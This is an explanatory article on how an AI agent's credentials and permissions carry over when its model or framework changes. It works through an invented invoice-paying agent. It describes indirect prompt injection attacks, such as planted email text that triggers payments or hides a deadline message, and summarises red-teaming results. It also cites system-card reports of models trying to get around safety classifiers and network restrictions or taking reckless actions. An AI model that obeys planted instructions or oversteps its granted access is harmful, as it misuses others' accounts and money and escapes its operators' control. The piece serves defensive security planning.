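# Managing an AI agent's credentials and permissions when its model or scaffold changes

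## Credentials, permissions and the parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next and then acts in other systems, such as by reading mail, editing files, querying databases or paying bills. The agent can access those systems because somebody gave it a key or token with permissions attached, usually when it ran a particular model inside particular software. The company may later upgrade to a newer model, switch suppliers or rebuild the agent on different software, and sometimes the supplier swaps the model without the company doing anything. The old keys generally keep working. Managing an agent's access through such a change means deciding how much of that access the new system should get, who has to approve it, and when the old credentials stop working.

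### The model and the scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces text, and has no mailbox or network connection of its own. Everything that lets it act belongs to the scaffold, the software around the model: the standing instructions, the loop that calls the model again after each step, the memory, the tools and the connections to outside services. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent in nearly the same way, describing hybrid software with a model, a memory and tools through which it acts on an external environment. In the paper's terms, retrieval tools fetch information and execution tools change something, for instance by writing a file, sending an email or running a command.

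Many developers build the scaffold from an agent framework, a ready-made library that supplies the loop, the memory and the connectors. A common way to connect tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes MCP as a protocol for discovering and using outside tools and data in a consistent way.

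*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), treats an agent as a client application like any other. The agent sends requests to servers, which have to work out who is calling and what that caller may do.

### An invoice agent

Take an invented company whose accounts department runs an invoice agent. The agent reads suppliers' invoices in a mailbox, matches them against an order database and pays them. It runs model A in framework X, and it holds three credentials:

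- a mailbox token, good for reading and sending mail
- an order-database key, good for reading and writing
- a payments key with a cap of 10,000 euros a day

Its access tokens last 60 minutes. The company now wants to run the same job on model B in framework Y.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number, and the agent writes to the supplier to ask for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude models, and other providers follow much the same pattern.

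1. The scaffold sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a format for its inputs; one of them sends email. The mailbox token stays with the scaffold, or in whatever store the scaffold reads it from. This request does carry a secret, but a different one, namely the company's key for the model provider. An early example in Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* puts that key in a header of the request.
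2. The model writes a structured request: the name of the email tool, with the recipient and the text as inputs. The request contains no secret, and so far nothing has happened in the outside world.
3. The scaffold reads the request, applies any rules that the developer built in, fetches the mailbox token, attaches it and calls the mail service. For this moment the scaffold holds the secret in its working memory.
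4. The mail service now has the token as well. It checks that the token is valid and covers sending mail, then sends the message or returns an error.
5. The scaffold hands the result to the model as text, without the token. The model either asks for another tool or finishes.

In a well-built agent, the model never receives the mailbox token. According to Anthropic, Claude receives only the tool's description and its result. The scaffold and the mail service are both enforcement points, which are components outside the model that allow or refuse an action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that "the model proposes" and insist that the system around it must decide whether to permit the action.

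Some arrangements keep the secret outside the scaffold. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search and code execution, and the customer's scaffold only reads the result. With MCP, a separate tool server often sits between the scaffold and a service such as GitHub or Salesforce. The agent proves its identity to the tool server, which then has to log in to the service on the agent's behalf. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised this second login and that developers often built their own. A company that replaces its scaffold can therefore leave a working credential on a tool server that nobody thinks of as part of the agent.

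The basic version of the call doesn't identify the model that wrote the email, so the mail service would have accepted the same token from model B.

### Authentication and authorisation

The mail service makes two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation decides whether that caller may take the requested action. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to information. A principal is the entity that receives authorisations and so, in their phrase, "the unit of accountability". A permission is one form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it.

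If the invoice agent presents the payments key and requests a transfer of 12,000 euros, authentication succeeds because the key is genuine, but authorisation fails because the amount is over the daily cap. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, makes a similar distinction by giving services one error value for an invalid token and another for a token with insufficient scope.

When an agent acts for a person, the service has two parties to authenticate. South asks the service to establish that the agent software is the client it claims to be, and separately to authenticate the human user and record what that user meant to delegate. Authenticating both still doesn't show that a specific request is permitted because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid token and lack the authority for that request.

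### Kinds of credential

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that a caller may connect. The simplest is the API key, a long string of characters that a service issues once and typically accepts until somebody cancels it. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service that other programs call. Possessing the key is enough to connect, and Surapani and colleagues observe that the service can't tell the intended agent from a compromised one that presents the same key. The invoice agent uses API keys for its database and payments.

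OAuth, a more elaborate arrangement, was designed so that people would not have to give their passwords to outside applications. An application with the password had far more access than it needed, and the user could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) separates four roles. The resource owner can grant access, and the client is the application requesting it. The authorisation server issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data and accepts the tokens. In the invoice example, someone in the accounts department signs in with the mail provider and approves the agent's request. The provider's authorisation server then issues the scaffold an access token, so the agent never receives the department's password.

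An access token is a short-lived credential that the client presents with each request. It stands for a particular lifetime and a particular scope, the set of permissions that the token carries. The mailbox token's scope is reading and sending. Scopes are blunt instruments: Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope for sending email, which encodes neither the recipient nor the task. Behind the token stands the grant, the decision by a person or organisation to give the agent these permissions, with whatever conditions they set. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for a credential that represents the owner's decision.)

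Access tokens expire, so a client may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, never to the service that holds the data. The invoice agent's scaffold holds a refresh token for the mailbox. Sixty minutes after an access token is issued, the mail service rejects it, and the scaffold uses the refresh token to get a new access token without involving anyone in the accounts department.

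The 60-minute limit reduces the damage a stolen access token can do, but it hardly restricts the agent's access. Any software with the refresh token (and the client's own secret, where the server requires one) can get new access tokens for as long as the authorisation server allows.

A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The account is an identity, and the program still needs a key or token to use it. Companies have run ordinary software on service accounts for years. Agents could have their own accounts too, but most seem not to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. When agents share a key, it is hard to tell which agent did something, let alone which version of that agent.

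With workload identity, the platform that runs a program issues the program its own identity, which isn't tied to a user or an account. A widely used standard for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). An authority inspects properties of the running process and then issues it a short-lived certificate, so the developer has no long-lived key to store. Checkable evidence of what is running is called attestation. This form of it is limited because the evidence covers only the process. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". A process that calls model B over the network can look exactly like the process that called model A yesterday.

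### Where the secret is kept

Where the scaffold gets a credential affects how easily that credential can leak or be carried into a new system by accident.

A configuration file is the least protected of the usual places to store a key. It sits next to the program's code, so anyone who copies the folder copies the key, and developers sometimes upload such files to shared code repositories by accident. Developers also tend to carry the file over when they port the agent to a new framework. An environment variable, a value that the operating system passes to a program at startup, keeps the key out of the code. But all code inside that program can read it, and an agent with a tool for running shell commands may be able to print it.

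A vault is a separate service that stores secrets and releases them only to callers it recognises. It gives the company one place to see who fetched a key, replace it and stop handing it out. The scaffold still holds the secret briefly, which a stricter design avoids. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's documentation, records a setup in which a proxy adds the secret to each request as it leaves the agent's sandbox (the isolated environment where its code runs), so the sandbox never contains the secret.

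The worst place for a key is the model's context, the text that the model reads on each call. A key gets there when somebody pastes it into the instructions or when a tool returns a file that contains it. The model can then repeat the key in any output, the model provider receives it with every call, and copies can end up in logs and in the agent's memory. If the next agent inherits that memory, it also inherits the key, regardless of what anyone decided about its permissions. Removing the key from the vault leaves these copies in place, so the company has to cancel the key.

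### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that security engineers quote most from the eight design principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening section of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. Every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interfere with one another and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They compare it with the military rule of "need-to-know".

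Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation, two other principles on the same list, also matter here. Under fail-safe defaults, a system starts with no access and requires a reason for each permission, because people quickly notice a mistaken refusal but may miss a mistaken permission. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and wanted such results updated whenever authority changes.

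The invoice agent's permissions are already doubtful by this standard, even before its model changes. If the agent only compares invoices with orders, it doesn't need write access to the database. If it marks orders as paid, it probably needs to write to only one field. The payments key is a standing permission, which means it stays available whether or not a task needs it. The cap helps, but an error that went unnoticed from Monday to Friday could still cost 50,000 euros.

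The rule also assumes that somebody can say in advance what the job requires. Booth and colleagues list how to do this as an open question when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment.

### What can change

An agent can change in at least four ways that raise questions about its access, and these changes differ in how much of the old system they keep.

| Change | What is new | What stays the same |
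|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | The model and its behaviour | The scaffold, the provider and its key, all credentials for outside services |
| Switch to another model provider | The model, the provider's key, the format of tool calls, any tools that the provider runs | Most of the scaffold, all credentials for outside services |
| Hosted model name pointed at a new version | The model and its behaviour | Everything on the company's side, including the model name in its code |
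| Move to another framework | The loop, the memory format, the tool definitions, often the wording of instructions and the place where secrets are kept | Possibly the model; the accounts and permissions at outside services |

A company may not know when the model behind a hosted model name has changed. Most companies rent a model over the network and request it by name, and some names are aliases. Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* introduced names ending in "latest" so that developers could try new features without updating their code. Google replaces the model behind such a name at each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists similar aliases that automatically switch to each new stable model.

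The model behind a name can change within months. Google pointed its "latest" Flash alias at Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Requests for a specific version can also go to a different model. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, it pointed that name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released for general use eight weeks earlier, now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

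A company can check afterwards which model answered a request. A reply to Ravi_Sharma87 in the Google developer forum thread *Inconsistent Model Name* explains that the metadata and the bill show the specific model even when the request used the alias. This is useful for an audit, but by then the new model has already used the old permissions.

Suppliers can change a scaffold too. Google also hosts a ready-made agent, Antigravity, and on 17 September 2026 it released a version with different built-in tools. The old version edited a file by rewriting all of it and searched for files with shell commands, while the new one replaces a range of lines and has built-in search tools. Google told customers who ran the agent in its remote sandbox and read only the final output that they needed to change only the agent's name in their code, which switched them to the new tools.

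Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identities of the model (the trained weights), the agent (its configuration, including its instructions and tools), the workload (the running process) and the delegation (what a person or organisation has authorised). Pointing a model name at different weights changes only the model's identity. Moving to another framework changes the agent's configuration and usually the running process, but may leave the model unchanged. Neither change alters the delegation by itself, so the tokens still represent what somebody approved for the earlier system.

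The invoice agent's move changes both its model and its framework. The agent with model A in framework X is the predecessor, and the agent with model B in framework Y is the successor. Carry-over means that the predecessor's credentials or permissions pass to the successor, by decision or by default. Here, the default is that a developer spends a few minutes copying the mailbox credentials and the two keys into framework Y's settings. Model B can then read the department's mail, rewrite its orders and spend 10,000 euros a day.

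## How an agent's use of access differs from that of conventional software

Most companies upgrade conventional software without reconsidering what it may access. This usually works because the program's code determines which of its permissions it uses. In an agent, this depends largely on the model's output while the agent is running, so a new model can change how the agent uses the same permissions.

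### The invoice job as an ordinary program

Suppose the company had written its invoice job as an ordinary program on a service account, with the same three credentials. The program reads each new message, finds the order number by a fixed rule, looks up the order and pays if the amounts match. Its mailbox token would let it write to anyone, but the one line of code that sends mail only sends a standard reminder to the address on the supplier's record. The database key covers every field of every order, but the only change the program makes is to mark an order as paid.

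Most of this access is surplus. The program normally does only what its code contains, so the surplus stays unused until somebody rewrites the program or breaks into it. The surplus is still a risk, because a thief who steals the database key can change every order. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted least privilege for ordinary programs too.

A packaged appliance is a device or ready-made system that a vendor sells for one job, such as an office scanner that emails documents. A scanner with a mailbox token doesn't start using the token to answer mail. The buyer usually can't read the scanner's code, but it has a specification and a short menu, so after an update the buyer can try every menu item and watch what the scanner sends.

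Conventional software updates can cause failures on a huge scale. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the losses at 5.4 to 10 billion dollars. But the affected machines failed in the same way, so a trial on a handful of them would probably have exposed the fault. Programmers can also compare the old and new code line by line. If version 2 of the invoice program starts changing the amounts on orders, they can find the line that causes it.

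No line of code restricts the invoice agent to sending reminders. Its email tool takes a recipient and a text, and the model writes both, so at any step the agent could use a permission that the ordinary program would never have used. When model A is replaced with model B, a person also can't usefully compare the two by reading them, because they differ in billions of numbers, which a company that rents the models never sees. The company can only run the new model and count what happens.

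### Four properties that set agents apart

Surapani and colleagues draw the same contrast with service accounts, which they describe as running a stable program against predefined resources. They list four properties that distinguish an agent.

One difference is that an agent decides which operations a goal calls for, which Surapani and colleagues call interpretive autonomy. The instruction "Deal with this week's invoices" states a goal without specifying any operations. Model A might pay the invoices that match and write to suppliers about the rest, while model B might also correct an order whose quantity looks wrong. The database key allows both. Because the name "invoice agent" is very little guide to what the caller will do, Surapani and colleagues hold that nobody can safely tie a credential to an application's name alone.

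Agents are also short-lived and made of parts (ephemeral and compositional, in the review's terms). An agent can start helper agents, such as one to plan the work and another to search the mailbox. These may exist for only a few seconds, but their effects last much longer. If an auditor asks a month later why the company paid a bill, the helper that chose to pay it will no longer exist. A new model may also divide the work differently, which changes how many helpers use the credentials and for what.

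Dynamic capability acquisition means that an agent can gain abilities while it runs. What it can do depends on the tool registry it consults as well as on its model. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. Nobody deploys code when this happens, so companies' software release controls may never apply.

The last property is multi-hop traversal, in which a request passes through several systems before any external action occurs. Each handover can lose information. The main agent may summarise the user's request for a helper, and the helper may then call a service with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. The service can then verify the caller but has no way to check whether the user wanted the action.

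Three of these properties have precedents in ordinary software. Cloud platforms start and stop programs within seconds, business systems pass requests along chains of services, and some programs load new components while running. Interpretive autonomy is much rarer in conventional code, and it makes the other three more serious. For example, the length of a chain matters more when each agent in it can reinterpret the task.

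Kurtz and Krawiecka add that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. The invoice agent may read a message about a supplier's new bank account, update the supplier's record and pay the next invoice. Each step could be part of its job, yet together they may send 8,000 euros to a fraudster. Both works are based on how agents are built and on earlier literature, and neither measures how often such things happen.

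### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a related failure in conventional software. A company ran a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable form, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records were stored. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

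The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's right. Hardy's confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party, takes instructions from another, and can't tell whose authority to use for a given request.

An agent that reads other people's messages is constantly in this position. Surapani and colleagues describe a case close to the invoice agent's. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance helper without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the helper pays with a valid credential. The payments service authenticates the caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's email started the process.

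Security researchers call planting such text indirect prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a form of the confused deputy, with three differences from the operating-system case. First, the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on everything in its prompt. Second, its authority comes from several parties, including the user, the company and the services. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document or email, whereas Hardy's customer had to give the compiler a file name directly.

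The probabilistic part matters most when the model changes. Programmers could fix the compiler by making it use the customer's own rights when it opened the customer's file, and the same trick would then fail every time. A language model has no equivalent line of code to fix. Training a model to ignore planted instructions makes the trick work less often, but it still sometimes works. How often it works depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the company can't assume that the rate is the same for model B as for model A.

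### Competence, affordance and authority

It is easy to say that a new model is "more powerful" and leave unclear whether that means cleverer or better connected. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate three things that such talk runs together:

- Competence is what the agent can infer or plan.
- Affordance is what the scaffold makes it possible to attempt, for instance by supplying a tool that writes files.
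- Authority is what the surrounding systems will actually permit on the user's behalf.

The invoice agent's competence comes mainly from the model, its affordance from the tools in the framework, and its authority from the mail service, the database and the payments service. The agent can take an action only if it has both the affordance and the authority to do so. The model's competence and dispositions determine what the agent does within those limits.

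In the ordinary invoice program, competence and affordance are hard to tell apart because the same code works out a payment and requests it. To make the program do something new, a programmer has to add instructions, which a reviewer can see. An agent's competence can change while its affordances stay the same. Model B may complete a twelve-step reorganisation of the order database that model A never managed, using the same database tool and the same key. Model A also had the authority to do this, but that authority looked harmless because model A couldn't make use of it.

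A change of framework can instead widen what an agent is able to attempt. If framework Y includes a tool for running shell commands, model B can attempt actions that framework X didn't offer, and any keys the shell can reach determine what it can access. A changed tool can also do more than the call implies, so Zhang and Zhang distinguish the effects an agent requests from the effects that occur. For example, two frameworks might both have a tool called "archive invoice", but one moves a file while the other also sends a copy to an outside storage service.

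Zhang and Zhang treat the model and its harness (their word for the scaffold) as a single unit that a user authorises. They group a switch of model or provider with changes to instructions, tool-handling code and persistent memory, because any of these can alter how the agent selects actions, interprets intent or handles failures. After such a change, the task may need more authority, less, or the same amount. They also argue that greater competence doesn't by itself justify greater authority, and that evidence of competence doesn't establish resistance to injection. These claims are inferences from how agents work, presented alongside proofs about a formal model. Zhang and Zhang ran no tests on agents, but other researchers have tested whether competence and resistance to injection go together.

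### Plug-ins and narrow tools

An accounting package that accepts plug-ins seems to be an exception to the contrast between agents and conventional software. Its publisher can't say in advance which permissions the package will use, because a plug-in written next year may use permissions that the package has always held but never needed. In that respect, the package resembles an agent that acquires tools at run time.

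A given version of a plug-in is code that somebody can inspect, and upgrading another component won't change how the plug-in approaches a task. Agents have something similar called a skill, which typically contains written directions for a job. The model chooses the tools as it goes, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the task and the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often mistake a skill for a precise workflow. A company could move a skill to a new model unchanged and get different actions from it.

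Pirch and colleagues compare the parts of an agent with those of an operating system. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel, the core that controls access to resources. Tools correspond to the system calls through which programs request those resources, and the language model corresponds to an untrusted user. On this comparison, replacing the model is more like letting a different person use a computer where somebody is already logged in than like updating a program. The computer will accept the new person's commands whether or not they are more careful than the last person.

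An agent differs less from conventional software when it has only one narrow tool. Suppose the company removes the mailbox and payment tools from its agent and leaves a single tool that sets an order's status to "matched" or "query". The tool's code now limits the agent's effects almost as firmly as the ordinary program did. If the scaffold provides no other way to act on outside systems, no model, however capable or badly behaved, can email a stranger or spend money.

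The model still chooses which orders to mark, and a wrong mark can be costly if another system pays every order marked "matched". So the narrow tool limits the kind of effect the model can have but doesn't ensure that the effect is correct. The tool must also restrict its inputs, because even a single tool, such as a shell or an email tool that accepts any recipient, can leave the model an enormous range of actions. The useful measure is how much choice the tools leave open. By that measure, some agents are close to conventional software, and some conventional software, such as a scripting console, is close to an agent.

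### Different models under the same attack

A good test of whether a new model will use old permissions differently would be to give several models identical tools, tasks and access. A public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, came fairly close. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results.

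Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and put the attacker's text in one place where an outsider could plausibly have planted it, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asked for help with urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking mail as read was part of the agent's job, so narrower permissions could not have prevented this attack without also preventing the work.

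Attackers succeeded against every model, but at very different rates. Their attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that the differences between models did not track capability uniformly.

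Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation that could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A company that picks its next model by capability scores therefore learns little about how that model will handle a hostile email.

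The percentages don't predict what would happen in the company's mailbox, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker rarely has. They also spread their effort unevenly, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The ordering of the models is more reliable, since most of them faced a similar number of participants (130 to 160) and the order stayed largely stable during the competition.

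A follow-up test reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A clean record can therefore mislead a company that replaces a robust model with a weaker one. The agent's mailbox may already contain planted instructions that failed against the old model, and the new model may read them when it looks through past messages.

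### When the newer model does better

The same follow-up test also shows improvement. The old attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro only 16%. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. But this can't explain the whole gap. The collection held at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those succeeded again, removing them would still leave Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at about 36%.

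Later tests suggest further progress. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, close to the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The rates were higher for the other versions of GPT-5.6, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

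The table shows how the measured rate of successful attack would have moved if a company had made some of these changes.

| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition, all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Old attacks rerun | 45% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning to Kimi K2 without | Old attacks rerun | 30% | 35% |
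| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 attempts | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna | Up to 15 attempts | 20.8% | 43.9% |

Each row compares two models on one test, and the percentages mean different things in different rows. The Kimi row shows that a setting can matter too. Switching off reasoning barely changes the model's name, and a company might do it just to save money.

Rankings can also reverse between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own average success rates for attacks that hide instructions in outside content. The rates were 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the most robust of the three instead of the least. Both results may be right, since the attacks and tasks differed, but a single published figure is not enough to choose between Sol and Luna for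 the invoice agent.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent sessions and replayed each one on the target model from the point where the planted text appeared. The report cautions that a session recorded with one model can produce unexpected behaviour in another, and that Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models. Such a test may miss weaknesses specific to another vendor's models. The safest comparison for a company is between its own old and new agents, on its own tasks.

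### Going beyond the task without an attacker

A model can also misuse access when nobody is attacking it. An agent that is blocked may look for a workaround, such as using a credential it found in a file or connecting to a service its task didn't require. Developers now report some of these cases in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same as for Claude Mythos 5, and judges that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

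At a rate below one in 10,000, the invoice agent would make up to one such attempt every 20 days if it called its model 500 times a day. The true figure could be far from this, because Anthropic's staff presumably give the model very different work. Such a low rate is also hard to check. A trial of 300 completions would miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 completions 97% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the company would need roughly 30,000 completions without a single case. Few companies will run such a trial before an upgrade, so they depend on the developer's monitoring to detect rare behaviour.

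*Section 4a*, hugobowne's secondary summary of Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked credentials or faced an outage. A change of framework is likely to create these conditions, since tokens go missing and connections break. If the pattern holds for other models, a company should expect the new agent to try access routes it has never tried before in the first days after a move.

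Successive models don't improve steadily on this kind of behaviour. According to a personal wiki, jc-aiwiki, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows substantially fewer reckless or destructive actions than Opus 4.7. But Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview on its tests of behaviour, and says that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, so a new model can be harder for strangers to hijack but slightly more likely to overstep on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that it acts against its developers' intentions) as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

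### The same model in a different scaffold

The scaffold changes behaviour too, although the evidence is thinner. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The headline figure for the same model in a browser was 31% before safeguards. For the older Opus 4.6, it lists published success rates from 0% to 78.6% across environments, in tests of up to 200 attempts. The model is the same within each set of figures, so the differences must come from its surroundings and the attacker's persistence.

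The competition's results are consistent with this. Attackers hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.9% of attempts when it called tools through text, and in 16.2% when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. But coding, tool use and computer use are different tasks, and attackers can hide instructions in different places in each, so these figures don't show what would happen if a company changed only the framework and kept the same model, task and credentials.

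A study by Pirch and colleagues of four open-source systems for running agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) helps explain why frameworks differ. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, filters its network traffic and keeps credentials where the agent can't directly reach them. IronClaw limits the web addresses that its sandboxed tools can contact, but its sandbox doesn't cover tools that run through an MCP server. Nanobot has no network filter. An agent that moved from NemoClaw to Nanobot with the same model and keys could send data to destinations that NemoClaw had blocked.

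None of the four isolates one tool's output from the next. Everything goes into the same context, where text from a hostile web page sits beside the user's instructions and can influence any later tool call. That context also holds many of the rules. Pirch and colleagues note that security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, and that later text can override it.

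This makes it easy to lose a protection without noticing when an agent moves to another framework. Framework X may contain code that refuses any payment to an account less than a week old. A developer who ports the agent to framework Y may find no place for such a rule and write it into the instructions instead, where it reads much the same. The rule, which framework X enforced for any model, now holds only when model B follows it. Because the company changed the model and the framework together, it has no record of how model B behaves under either framework.

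## How old permissions reach a new system

When the company moved to framework Y, it kept the payments key but lost the payment rule. A key works with any software that presents it, but many of the limits on its use exist only in the old scaffold's code.

A permission carries over deliberately when someone responsible for the resource considers the new system and decides it should have that permission. It carries over by default when nobody makes that decision and nothing stops the transfer. A payments service, for example, receives the same key either way, so the only way to tell which happened is to check for a record of the decision.

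Some transfers are deliberate overall but not for every permission they include. A developer who copies framework X's settings folder may have forgotten that it contains the payments key. A manager who approves "the upgrade to model B" may be thinking about quality and price, not about whether model B should be able to spend 10,000 euros a day.

Replacing an agent's scaffold gives people a chance to notice that old permissions are carrying over, because someone has to copy the credentials or connect the new software to them. When only the model changes, the scaffold keeps using the same credentials without anyone having to take that step.

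### Accounts, files and vaults

Old permissions reach a new system most simply when the service account stays the same. Permissions belong to the account, so they apply to whatever runs under it, and changing the model may take one line in a configuration file. The *CLI Commands Reference* for Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, describes a command that finds references to retired models in that file and can replace them. Hermes manages logins and stored keys with other commands, so the person who replaces the model has no particular reason to check those credentials.

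Agents that run on an employee's computer often have no account of their own. According to Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, these local agents use the employee's credentials, network position and access, so other systems can't tell the agent from the employee. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, classifies 68.6% of the agents in its customers' environments as local. An employee who switches coding agents gives the new one much the same access without transferring anything.

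Copying files is a more visible route, but people can easily lose track of what the files contain. Token Security found that a local agent has more than ten configuration files on average, scattered across the computer. A developer who copies whole folders to be safe will probably copy some forgotten keys. The keys also remain in the old folders and work until somebody cancels them.

With a vault, nobody has to copy the secret. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a manager that can hold API keys, OAuth client secrets and tokens for access that users have delegated. If the company lets framework Y log in to its vault as framework X did, Y can fetch everything X could. That includes the refresh token for the mailbox, which somebody in accounts approved when the agent ran model A. A search of framework Y's files would find no secrets, so the company might wrongly conclude that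 no access had carried over.

### What a migration tool copies

Some frameworks include a tool that imports agents from a rival framework. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* documents one that moves an agent from OpenClaw to Hermes. The tool always shows a preview first, and it copies API keys only if the user adds an option for secrets. In an earlier version of the guide from April (*Migrate from OpenClaw*, 2026), the default was a full import that included secrets, and users had to choose a different preset to leave out their API keys.

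According to Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents*, the setup wizard in a fresh Hermes installation looks for the folders of OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents, and offers to import what it finds. If it finds more than one agent, it shows a checklist with every box ticked. For OpenClaw, the wizard still adds the secrets option itself, so the import includes API keys and messaging bot tokens. The user has to confirm the preview, but someone who wants a working agent will probably accept the whole list.

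OpenClaw's tool for importing from Hermes copies API keys only if the user accepts a separate prompt about credentials. Asking separately makes the user more likely to decide deliberately, but a single answer still covers all the keys.

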